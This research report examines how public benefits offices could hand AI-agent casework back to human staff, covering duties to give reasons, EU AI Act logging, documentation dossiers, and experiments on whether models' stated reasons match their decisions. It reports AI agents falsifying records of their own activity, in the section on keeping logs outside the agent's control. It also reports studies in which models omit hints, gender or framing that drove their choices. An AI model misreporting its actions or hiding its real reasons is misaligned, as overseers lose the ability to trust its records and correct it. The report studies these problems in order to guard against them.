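Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency making rules cannot delegate the reasoning entirely to AI. The APA allows an agency to adopt a rule only after considering material the public submitted, and the Supreme Court requires agencies to examine the data and explain their choices. They conclude that Congress expected officials to think policy problems through, and that an agency that rubber-stamps a model's proposal has abdicated that duty. They cite a DOGE plan that gave a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal to repeal a rule.

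Ascher and Lewis also draw on older cases about mathematical models, in which courts required agencies to explain a model's assumptions and know its limits. By analogy, an agency that uses a language model would have to explain how it chose the model, how it prompted it, how it checked the outputs and why it considers them reliable. They call their analysis provisional and accept that pure rubber-stamping may prove unrealistic.

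For a hand-back, Ascher and Lewis's argument about explaining the method is the more valuable of the two. An official who has thought a decision through can explain it to a successor only while she still works there. An account of the method would preserve the prompts and the results of the checks, perhaps including sample cases with the right answers, which new staff could practise on. However, Ascher and Lewis are writing about rules, and courts might not require such an account for each of several thousand benefit claims.

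Coglianese, in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, thinks an agency may rely on AI for more than Ascher and Lewis would allow, provided it has validated the tool. In his example of unlawful reliance, the Environmental Protection Agency sets its ozone standard by asking ChatGPT. When he asked ChatGPT where to set the standard, it recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. The agency could not adopt that figure on ChatGPT's recommendation alone, he argues, because the model predicts which words are likely to answer the question and does not compare what would happen under each standard. The agency also sets only one national standard for each pollutant, so it has no series of similar decisions to check the answer against.

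When a task is repeatable, an agency can compare a tool's results with known answers or with human decisions. If the tool does better than people, Coglianese sees almost nothing in administrative law to stop the agency from relying on it.

Both articles quote an appeals court's statement that ultimate responsibility must remain "with the agency rather than the computer", but they differ over what that responsibility involves. Ascher and Lewis hold that an official must have considered the reasons, whereas Coglianese holds that it can be enough for the agency to have shown that the tool works.

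Benefit claims are repeatable, and an office that had an official deliberate over each one would save little work by using agents. So Coglianese's approach seems more workable for them, but it would leave a successor with less information. She couldn't work out what to do about a bonus from a test showing that the agents decide 95 claims in 100 correctly.

Coglianese argues that an agency that deliberately refused to use a tool proven better than people would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily. If he is right, a voluntary hand-back, like the repeal in *State Farm*, would need a justification that could survive review. An agency could easily justify the change if its vendor had gone bankrupt, but if it simply preferred human caseworkers, it would need evidence that they do the job at least as well or that some other benefit outweighs the extra errors.

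The US duty also has less force where courts cannot enforce it, because officials who expect no review have less reason to write down why they acted. Two Supreme Court emergency orders in 2025 suggested that many challenges to ended grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which awards money and has no general power to overturn an agency's decision. The Authors Guild plaintiffs in the NEH case conceded that these orders appeared to rule out their APA claims. In other litigation the government has argued that DOGE is an advisory body and not an agency under freedom of information law, which would probably put it outside the APA too. McMahon resolved neither point. These limits affect benefit claimants less, because they often have a separate statutory right to go to court.

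### European duties to explain

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a duty to give reasons as part of the right to good administration. It binds the EU's own institutions, and national authorities have a similar duty when they apply EU law. Under long-standing case law of the EU's Court of Justice, the reasons must be clear enough for the person to understand the decision and for a court to review it. The full denial would probably meet this standard, unlike the boilerplate one. But as in the United States, the authority does not have to explain how it would decide a slightly different case.

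Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system seriously affects them. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The authority must clearly and meaningfully explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. That explanation could show whoever takes over the work which steps the AI agents did and which people did. But the authority has to explain only when someone asks, so an office that received few requests might have written few explanations by the time its agents stopped.

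The Court of Justice's reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is relevant to any automated decision about a person, though the case concerned a private company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

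An explanation of how different data would have changed the result is close to what a successor needs. In the benefits office it might read: "If your employer had paid the bonus in only one of the last three years, we would not have counted it." That sentence begins to show which bonuses the office counts, which the full denial did not. Each explanation covers only one claimant's circumstances, but several hundred would give new staff a fair idea of the office's practice. The office could produce them by rerunning old claims with one fact changed, but only while it still has the agents, so it would have to start well before the hand-back.

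France's Constitutional Council set stricter conditions in June 2018, when it reviewed a law that allowed authorities to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The authority must control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in terms they can understand, how it applied the algorithm to their case. An authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

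An agent whose weights stay fixed does not revise its rules in the most obvious sense, so the ban on self-revising algorithms might not apply to it. The ban would be harder to avoid if the agent stored lessons from past claims and used them in later ones without an official's approval. The duty to explain in detail is hard to meet when the agent's practice comes only from its weights. The office could meet it most easily by writing the bonus rule into the standing instructions and checking that the agents followed it. New staff would then have the rule in writing. However, the French conditions apply only when the algorithm alone determines the decision. An authority might avoid them by having an official take a real part in each decision, and that official may still not know how the agents treat a bonus.

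## Logs, technical files and system dossiers

Duties to give reasons cover individual decisions, whereas documentation standards cover the system that makes them. The EU has put such standards into law, though the main ones do not apply yet. In the United States, a legal scholar has proposed that agencies compile a file on each system for courts to review.

### The EU's technical file

Article 11 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses eligibility for benefits, to write technical documentation before the system goes into use and to keep it up to date. An annex lists the contents, which include the system's purpose and versions, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the training data, the test results, the arrangements for human oversight and the changes made over the system's life. Article 18 requires the provider to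 keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service.

The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. If the invented benefits office were in an EU country and had built its agents on a vendor's model, it would probably be the provider. Its staff would have written the file and still have it after a hand-back. If the office had bought finished agents, the vendor would hold the file and would have to show it to regulators on request. The office would be entitled only to the instructions for use, which cover matters such as the system's capabilities, its limits and how to read its logs.

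Even the full file might not explain how the agents treated a Christmas bonus, because a practice that came from the model's weights is not one of the provider's design choices.

### Automatic logs and retention periods

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, let the provider monitor the system after sale, and let the organisation using it monitor its operation. These purposes all concern how the system behaves, so a log could meet them without showing what a claimant still has to send in.

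Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For a benefits agent, the Act requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which leaves much to the provider's judgement.

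Engineering guidance also concentrates on the system. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends an inference log, which records each run of the model, and unique identifiers that let engineers trace a fault back to the training data. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share high-risk work. It says many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor delegation, which such logs miss. If regulators accepted this interpretation, logs would become more useful to a successor, because they would show which steps people had done and where they had corrected the agent.

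Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and users must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. An office that had used its agents for three years and kept logs only for the minimum period would have lost the first two and a half years of them. A benefits system arguably needs a longer period, since appeals can take years, but the Act leaves the office to decide how long.

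These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems like the benefits agents, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", so an office that buys from such a firm may get a less detailed file. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 for systems already in use.

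### The Model and System Dossier

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US agencies compile a "Model and System Dossier" whenever they adopt an AI system that they will rely on in making rules or deciding cases. It would have at least nine elements:

1. Identity, scope and role: what the system does and does not do, whether it advises or decides, how much of its output people review, and whether the reviewers ever use their discretion.
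2. Data: what the system learned from, what it processes in operation, and any known gaps.
3. Performance: results on measures suited to the task, with separate figures for different populations and types of case.
4. Stress tests: attempts to make the system fail, the weaknesses they exposed, and the agency's reasons for deploying it despite any that remain.
5. Monitoring: how the agency will notice that results are drifting, and what triggers a review. Caputo's example is a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic that then has to assess long COVID.
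6. Explanations: what the system can show about a single decision, such as cited evidence or a written rationale, and how far anyone should trust it.
7. Change log: each retraining, new data source or change in processing, with the reason for it.
8. Responsibility: who owns the system, who may change it and who reviews it.
9. Vendor terms: rights to audit the system, get at the data and move to another supplier, plus anything the agency cannot document because of trade secrecy.

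The dossier would be part of the administrative record. In the humanities grants case, it would arguably have disclosed the use of ChatGPT from the start.

The first element is valuable for a hand-back because it shows which steps people were still doing. The change log would help with older claims if the agency counts a new version of the standing instructions as a change. Caputo mentions retraining, fine-tuning, data sources and processing but not instructions, although rewriting an agent's instructions can alter its decisions as much as replacing its model can. No element covers open cases or how to do the work by hand. Caputo designed the dossier for courts and auditors, who need neither.

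### Model changes and audits

A vendor's update could change how the agents treat bonuses even if the regulations stay the same. For any "material" change to a model, Caputo would require the agency to update the dossier, give public notice and explain the expected effect. Materiality would depend on four factors: whether approval rates or other outcomes shift, whether different considerations now drive the results, whether some populations fare differently, and whether the system's basic structure has changed. If the change effectively amended a rule, the agency would also have to follow the normal procedure for amending rules.

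Caputo suggests detecting shifts in reasoning by running the same test cases before and after retraining. He proposes comparing activity inside the model, but comparing its decisions would also be useful. Cases with bonuses paid in one, two and three of the last three years would show new staff what cutoff the agents used and when it changed. This works only if the agency knows about the update, and vendors sometimes change a model without telling its users.

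Under Caputo's third proposal, "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had compiled the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed.

The more familiar alternative is for agencies to translate an AI system's output into ordinary reasons that courts can review. Caputo argues that this invites explanations made up after the fact, which may have nothing to do with what drove the decision. A court would learn that the agency can explain the output plausibly, but not whether the system works. He accepts that human officials also give pretextual reasons, but thinks the problem may be worse with AI.

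This is a good argument against using translated reasons as proof, but a weaker one against writing them, and Caputo wants claimants to get individual explanations. Whoever takes over the work needs these explanations too, and audits can make them more trustworthy. Caputo recommends checking a system's explanations against the evidence they cite and against its behaviour in similar cases. If the office reruns a case with one fact changed and the result supports the agents' stated reason for counting a bonus, it has a tested rule to give its new staff.

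### What studies of agents' documentation found

Published documentation for agents is much better on what they can do than on how to correct them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents on agents, made up of 46 research papers and 17 other sources such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They counted how many clearly showed each feature:

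| Feature | Documents, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Traces of what it did | 37 |
| Where a person or policy can stop it | 6 |
| Whether the checker is independent of the agent | 4 |
| How to recover from a wrong action | 2 |
| How someone can challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so typical documentation may well include less. But most of the sample is research papers, whose authors had little reason to describe an appeals procedure. The counts also cover only public documents, and an agency's internal files could be better. Still, an office that bought an agent and relied on its published documentation would probably find little on how to repair a wrong decision.

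Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, tried to grade released agents on how well they were engineered. Language models rated 30 public code repositories on 40 capabilities, such as whether a run can continue without limit, and fixed rules turned the ratings into a level from 0 to 7. The raters saw only code and documentation, which capped the level at 2. Seventeen agents reached level 1 and one reached level 2. The other twelve got no level because the raters had not been shown the files they needed.

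These levels are weak evidence about the agents because Naik and colleagues, who all work at one company, revised the rules after seeing the first results and have not yet validated the levels. Their repeat tests are more informative. When the raters judged the same evidence again, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but when they saw a different selection of files, only 11 of 22 did. A new team that inherits half of an agent's files might also misjudge it.

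Neither study looked at government agencies. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency, and only one official described an AI-specific governance body with formal authority. Well-established oversight generally existed only where a law required it. Compliance units became involved at particular events, such as a new project or a new kind of data, and generally not continuously after approval. A file written for such an approval describes the system as it was that day, but the hand-back may come three years and many instruction changes later. If agencies document mainly what the law requires, the Omnibus has probably delayed much of this work by sixteen months.

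### A log entry for one denied claim

The invented entry below is for the claimant in the full denial letter. The last two columns show which fields an auditor needs to check the refusal and which a caseworker needs to handle what happens next.

| Field | Entry | Auditor | Caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and action | Claim 20417, action 38 | Yes | Yes |
| Time | 14 May 2026, 10:42:07 | Yes | No |
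| Model | Vendor's model, version 4.2 | Yes | No |
| Standing instructions | Version 17, approved by the head of claims policy on 2 March | Yes | Yes |
| Authority | Agent may refuse claims without a human signature | Yes | No |
| Documents read | Application, payslips for February to April, employer's letter on past bonuses | Yes | Yes |
| Database query | Earnings database, 10:41:52, result $1,950 a month | Yes | Yes |
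| Finding | Income $2,050 a month, limit $2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Reason | Employer paid the $1,200 bonus in each of the last three years, so it is regular income | Yes | Yes |
| Action | Refused the claim, blocked payment, sent the letter | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | None | Yes | No |
| Open question | Claimant says the bonus will stop this year; employer has not answered a letter of 3 May | No | Yes |
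| Promise | Office will look again if the employer confirms this by 30 June | No | Yes |
| Next deadline | Appeal by 13 July | No | Yes |

A log built for Article 12 would probably include most of the auditor's fields, though perhaps not the reason. It could easily lack the last three, because they describe the claim rather than the system. Without them, a caseworker who received the employer's confirmation in June might not know about the promise, and might break it by filing the confirmation under a closed claim.

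Several fields depend on material outside the entry. "Version 17" is useful to the caseworker only if the office kept the text of version 17. Canale (2026) argues in *The Last Human Gate* that a decision record should identify the policy, the state of the sources and the mandate under which the decision was made. The entry does this in its rows on instructions, documents and authority. It also names the official who approved the instructions, following the proposal in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) to attach a named person to every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. The proposal is aimed at accountability, but the name also gives the caseworker someone to ask.

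The auditor and the caseworker can share one log. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each kind of reader (developers, operators, auditors, users and other affected people) a different view of the record, with every view linked to the same action number. A successor taking over the work would also need a view.

### Keeping logs outside the agent's control

The software that runs the agent should write the log, because it handles every request and reply and can copy them as they pass. It should store the copies where the agent has no permission to change them. If the model wrote the log, an ordinary error could record a database query that never ran. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI falsified some records of their own activity, though investigators did not see them successfully edit the authoritative log, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning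 and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

Fields recorded by software outside the model are more reliable than those the model writes itself. In the entry for claim 20417, the software can directly record the time, the versions, the documents it supplied and the result of the query, but the reason for counting the bonus comes from the model. The log can prove that the model wrote this reason at 10:42, but not that the reason produced the refusal.

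### What documentation costs

Documentation written mainly to survive lawsuits can take a lot of work. Caputo's example is the US air-quality standard for fine particles, where changing one number took three years and a 200-page preamble. The dossier he proposes could add to this burden, but he expects it to save work overall because an agency can reuse one evaluation across many decisions. He would also require less documentation for low-stakes systems.

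Canale counts checking, correction and maintenance as part of the human work that an AI system requires, and shows that automating most cases can still increase the total. Time spent on a dossier should be counted too. If the benefits office spent 2,000 staff hours a year on its dossier and handled 100,000 claims, the dossier would take a little over a minute per claim. In a small programme with 1,000 claims a year, the same work would take two hours per claim, perhaps more than the agents saved.

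A log is easy to produce, but someone has to check it. In Canale's tests on 300 synthetic projects, three models had to produce complete review records, with the decision, findings, evidence and authority all correct. The best model did this in 95% of individual reviews but got every review right in only 77% of projects. For the weakest model, the figures were 74% and 25%. The models had the rules and facts in structured form, which a benefits office often would not have.

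Checking one in a hundred of the 6,000 open claims, at ten minutes each, would take ten hours. That would be enough to find a common fault, such as missing promises, but not to correct it in every file. An office without the resources for a full dossier could still keep every dated version of its standing instructions and add the caseworker's three fields to its log.

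## Experiments on whether an AI system's stated reasons predict its decisions

A new caseworker who finds the model's reason for a decision in the log needs to know whether she can rely on it. A reason justifies a decision if its facts are right and the rules support the result, but the model may have reached that result for a different reason. For example, the claimant with the Christmas bonus may have an income over the limit, but the agents might have refused her because her application was handwritten.

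Anyone with the file and the regulations can check the justification for a decision, but finding its cause takes an experiment. Researchers change one fact in the input, run the model again to see whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation mentioned that fact. If the agents denied the handwritten application but paid the claim when the office typed it out and changed nothing else, the handwriting caused the denial and the letter didn't mention it.

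*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a fact that affected the decision, and unsound if it cites a fact that made no difference. Its example of incompleteness comes from an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 had to choose the better-qualified of two candidates for a nursing job. The model preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the two genders, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited skills and age but never gender.

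### What explanations leave out

A common version of the test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user likes option B. Luo and colleagues took the questions where the hint had changed the model's answer and counted how often its explanation mentioned the hint. After a correction for chance, the rate was 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B, both small models.

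Larger models also leave out factors that affect their decisions. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), which tested models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, changing how a report was framed flipped between half and four-fifths of a selected set of decisions. The models' rationales mentioned the framing in only 20–68% of cases. The paper notes that changed wording is harder to name than a changed number, which may partly explain the gap. In the benefits office, the equivalent might be an employer who writes "annual bonus" in one letter and "thank-you payment" in another.

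Reasoning models write out a long text before they answer, and that text seems to include more of what influenced the answer than the answer itself does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, by a keyword count across 12 open-weight models, a hint was acknowledged in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Keywords are a crude measure, and reasoning texts have gaps too. The same paper summarises a 2025 Anthropic study in which models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. Still, the difference is a reason to keep the agents' working notes along with the letters.

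The stated reason for a refusal is often that something is missing. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between candidates and name a fact that a rejected candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi then inserted a sentence stating that fact and asked again. In two of six comparisons, this changed the choice significantly more often than an irrelevant sentence did. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile already contained the fact. A caseworker who inherits a refusal for "no April payslip" should probably look for the payslip before writing to the claimant.

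### Predicting the next decision

These experiments can show that a reason is incomplete, but a successor mostly wants to know how the agents would have decided the next claim. The closest measure of this is counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees the original case, its outcome and the explanation, but cannot run the system. The score is the share of altered cases in which the reader correctly predicts the system's answer.

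Suppose the invented office takes the claim with the $1,200 bonus, makes 20 altered versions and runs the agents on all of them. A caseworker predicts each decision twice, first from the original claim and its outcome, then from those plus the full denial letter.

| What the office changed | Altered claims | Correct without the letter | Correct with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the bonus | 6 | 4 | 6 |
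| Monthly wages | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Number of years with a bonus | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Claimant adds that the bonus will stop | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 14 |

She scored 14 out of 20 (70%) with the letter and 60% without it, so the letter added only 10 percentage points. It helped with amounts and wages because it showed the calculation. It didn't cover what happens after two years of bonuses, so she still had to guess there. It misled her on the last group, because the agents paid these claims and nothing in the letter suggested that they would.

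*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply the measure to free-form explanations. It leaves out altered cases that the explanation does not settle. Doing the same here would remove the six claims on the number of years and raise her score to 11 out of 14, or 79%. For a hand-back, those claims should stay in, because the caseworker has to decide them too. Chen and colleagues found a score of about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions. They also found that explanations people considered more plausible did not predict the models' answers any better.

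Later work subtracts what the reader could have predicted without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest possible gain. For the caseworker, that is 10 points out of a possible 40, or 25%. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 altered cases. Most came from real datasets on topics such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and each differed from its original in one or two features. Five other models acted as readers. Every model's explanations helped the readers predict its decisions, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%.

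This is the best evidence that stated reasons carry information about later decisions, though the absolute gains were only 4 to 11 points. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five readers to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the genders were reversed.

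Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude models and from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. They treat the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The small size of the difference may be more useful to a successor, because most of what the readers learned came from a sensible account of the case, which an outsider could also write. If an office's agents left only boilerplate letters, the office could therefore have another model write reasons for the old decisions and might lose little predictive value. It could not use those later reasons to defend the decisions on appeal.

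People may benefit less than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The study is small and GPT-4 is an old model, but new caseworkers could easily become overconfident in the same way after reading a few hundred well-written letters. The volunteers did best when the explanation stated a criterion that they could apply to the new question. This suggests that the benefits office's letters would be more useful if they gave the rule on bonuses than if they only described the claimant's circumstances.

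It is less clear whether working notes would serve a successor better than letters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested three small models on questions about Wikipedia passages. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer improved a reader model's predictions by 18 to 24 points, while an explanation written after the answer improved them by 3 to 4. But much of the benefit came from what the reasoning revealed about the passage. One model's reasoning also improved predictions of other models' answers, by 18 points on average compared with 24 for its own. The study with volunteers found no clear advantage for step-by-step reasoning when models did the predicting, and neither did Chen and colleagues.

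Developers can train a model to give more faithful reasons, but the measured improvement depends heavily on the test. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that let a second model predict their answers. The second model's accuracy rose by 35 points on tests with planted hints, but by 2 points on tests with more general changes to the question. When a vendor claims that its model gives faithful reasons, an agency should therefore ask which kind of test the vendor used.

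### How close the tests come to casework

Most of these tasks are much simpler than a benefit claim. The model reads a short text, picks one of a few options and explains its choice. An agent may make forty tool calls on one claim over several weeks, and misreading a payslip early on can affect everything after it. Real files also rarely contain hints about the right answer. Mayne and colleagues' descriptions of patients and employees are closer to casework, but no regulation governs a question such as whether an employee will leave soon.

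*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) is the closest to this report in subject matter. It used simplified versions of the federal rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid, along with four sets of rules for software systems. An ordinary program applied the rules, and 20 language models explained its denials. The study therefore tests whether a model can justify a program's decision, and gives no evidence on whether a model reports the reasons for its own decisions.

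In one case a family had assets above the public housing limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which bars admission. Gemma-4-12B's explanation mentioned only the assets. That reason was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home. A successor reading the explanation could also reasonably but wrongly conclude that owning a home doesn't matter.

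Arunkumar V counted an explanation as usable if changing the facts it cited could reverse the denial. When a denial had several independent grounds, the strongest commercial models gave usable explanations in 92–99% of cases and small open models in 23–70%. With four or more grounds, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Asking for every rule that caused the denial raised the scores of all 14 open models that had started below 90%. The benefits office could add this one-sentence request to its standing instructions.

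When Gemma-4-31B had to explain denials without seeing the written policy, its score fell from 97% to 58%, and its score on public housing fell from 100% to 15%. An office that kept records of its outcomes but lost its old policy text should expect little help from a model in working out why it refused people.

### Human officials' reasons

Human officials may also give reasons that had no part in their decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

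Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, had 120 people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. In some trials the experimenters secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had.

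These experiments are good evidence that people, like AI systems, invent reasons. They don't show that caseworkers and AI agents are equally unreliable. Choosing stockings takes a few seconds and has no written rules, so it is a poor model of a reasoned benefit decision, and no study described here compares caseworkers and AI agents on the same benefit claims.

In later work by Johansson's group, people who had defended the wrong face were more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. So an official who invents a reason can end up following it in later decisions. But an agent with fixed weights that never sees its old letters has no such tendency, and its next decision may not follow the reason it gave for the last one.

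### What overseers and successors can use

The cause of a decision matters for accountability even if the stated reason is sound. If the agents deny a woman's claim but would have paid the same claim from a man, a letter that correctly calculates her income conceals discrimination. An auditor would have to rerun altered claims to find it. Even a true account of what would have changed the result may not give a claimant enough to contest it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that such accounts are poor at revealing errors in data or computation. A claimant may learn that she would have qualified with $60 less income, but not that the earnings database had confused her with someone else.

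A successor can still use a sound reason that did not cause the agents' decisions. If counting a bonus after three years is lawful and workable, she can apply that rule from now on. But if the agents followed some other pattern, similar claimants would get different results before and after the hand-back, and she might not notice. A simulatability test would give her some idea in advance of how large those differences will be.

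Luo and colleagues propose a way to make a model's decision match its stated reason. After the model answers, a second model removes every fact that the explanation did not cite, and the first model decides again from what is left. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, the correlation between how much a fact mattered and how often the explanation cited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. In a benefits office, this would roughly double the model's work, and the second model might remove a fact that the regulations require the office to consider.

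Keeping a copy of the model would not make the reasons unnecessary. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave a predictor model three tools for reading another model's internal activity, and none improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. Direct experiments worked better. In one, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters. An investigation of 5 to 15 such experiments cost about $1–2 in model fees, so the office could investigate 200 puzzling refusals for $200–400, plus the staff time to choose them and record the results.

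## Keeping rules and working knowledge outside the model's weights

If the invented office had written its bonus rule down and made the agents apply the written version, new caseworkers would not have to work the rule out from old letters or experiments on the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers already put memory, procedures and tool interfaces into the text and software around the model, mainly to make agents more reliable. Some of that text could also help people when a function is handed back to them.

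### Where an agent's knowledge can sit

An agent can draw on knowledge in at least seven places, and many agents use several of them.

| Location | Can staff read it? | Can staff correct it? | Can the office move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights shaped by general training | No | No, they can only override it with instructions | Only with the whole model, which the vendor usually owns |
| Weights tuned on the agency's cases | No | Only by training again, which may change other behaviour | Only with that model |
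| Standing instructions | Yes | Yes, by editing the text | Yes |
| Searchable document store | Yes | Yes, by editing the documents | Yes, though the new system may have to rebuild the search index |
| Notes the agent writes for itself | Usually | Yes, once they find the wrong note | Yes, but another model may get less from them |
| Executable rules | Yes, with some training | Yes, with a programmer and tests | Yes, if the new system can run the language |
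| Stored example cases | Yes, but no single case states the rule | Yes, by removing or relabelling a case | Yes, subject to privacy rules |

Tuning, which is extra training on a narrower set of examples, is worse for a hand-back than general training. The sense of "regular income" a model gets from general training was never the office's own, and another vendor's model may well have a similar one. But if the office tunes the model on 50,000 of its past decisions, its own practice goes into numbers that nobody can read. Even if the office kept those decisions, they contain outcomes but not the rule. Tuning is probably the exception, since most deployed agents run on fixed weights because of the cost and complexity of repeated training, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026).

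Stored example cases have a similar weakness. The software adds past claims that resemble the new one to the prompt, and the model imitates them. A caseworker can read the same claims but has to infer the rule herself. *SkillForge* (2026) describes an alternative from cloud technical support, where software turned past tickets and the documents staff had cited in them into written instructions and reference files for an agent. The benefits office could do the same with its closed claims, and a new caseworker would probably learn more from those files than from the claims.

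### How an agent searches a document store

A full set of manuals can be too long or too expensive to include in every prompt, so software finds the relevant passages. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, describe a simple version for an agent that answers a bank's customers about referral bonuses. In the benefits office it would work like this:

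1. The office keeps its policies as text files and lists the files in the standing instructions.
2. The agent reads a claim that mentions a Christmas bonus and writes a short query, such as "bonus".
3. The search software looks for that word in every line of the files. It returns a few matches, each with the file name, the line number and the surrounding text.
4. The model asks for more of a promising file or tries another word.
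5. The software adds the passages to the prompt, and the model decides the claim.

A caseworker could run the same search by hand and get the same passages. However, word search fails if the agent searches for "thank-you payment" because the employer's letter calls the bonus that. A common alternative uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. The software computes one for each passage and one for the query, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. This can connect "thank-you payment" with "bonus", but it is harder for staff to see why a search missed something. With either method, staff can still read the documents themselves.

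An AI agent, like a new caseworker, could have the right page of the manual open and still get the claim wrong. In 207 conversations, Stoianov and colleagues replaced their agent's search results with the correct passages. The share of answers with unsupported statements or broken rules barely moved, from 8.3% to 8.2%. Their store had only 12 files, so the agent had little trouble searching it. A harder test uses about 700 banking policy documents. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports that the best models completed only about 40% of its tasks, even when researchers put the critical documents straight into the prompt.

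### Rules written as program code

The office could also write its rules so that a computer applies them directly. In ordinary language, the bonus rule might be: "If an employer has paid a bonus in each of the last three years, count it as regular income and spread it over twelve months. Refuse the claim if monthly income is over $2,000." In simplified code it would be:

```
if years_with_bonus == 3:
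    income = wages + bonus / 12
else:
    income = wages

if income > 2000:
    refuse the claim
```

An agent or a caseworker reads the payslips and enters three facts: wages of $1,950, a bonus of $1,200 and three years of bonuses. The program adds $100 a month for the bonus and refuses the claim because $2,050 is over the limit. With two years of bonuses, income would stay at $1,950 and the claimant would pass the income test. The program gives the same answer whether a model or a person entered the facts, so staff can keep using it after the agents stop. Writing the code also makes someone decide what happens after two years of bonuses, which the full denial letter did not specify.

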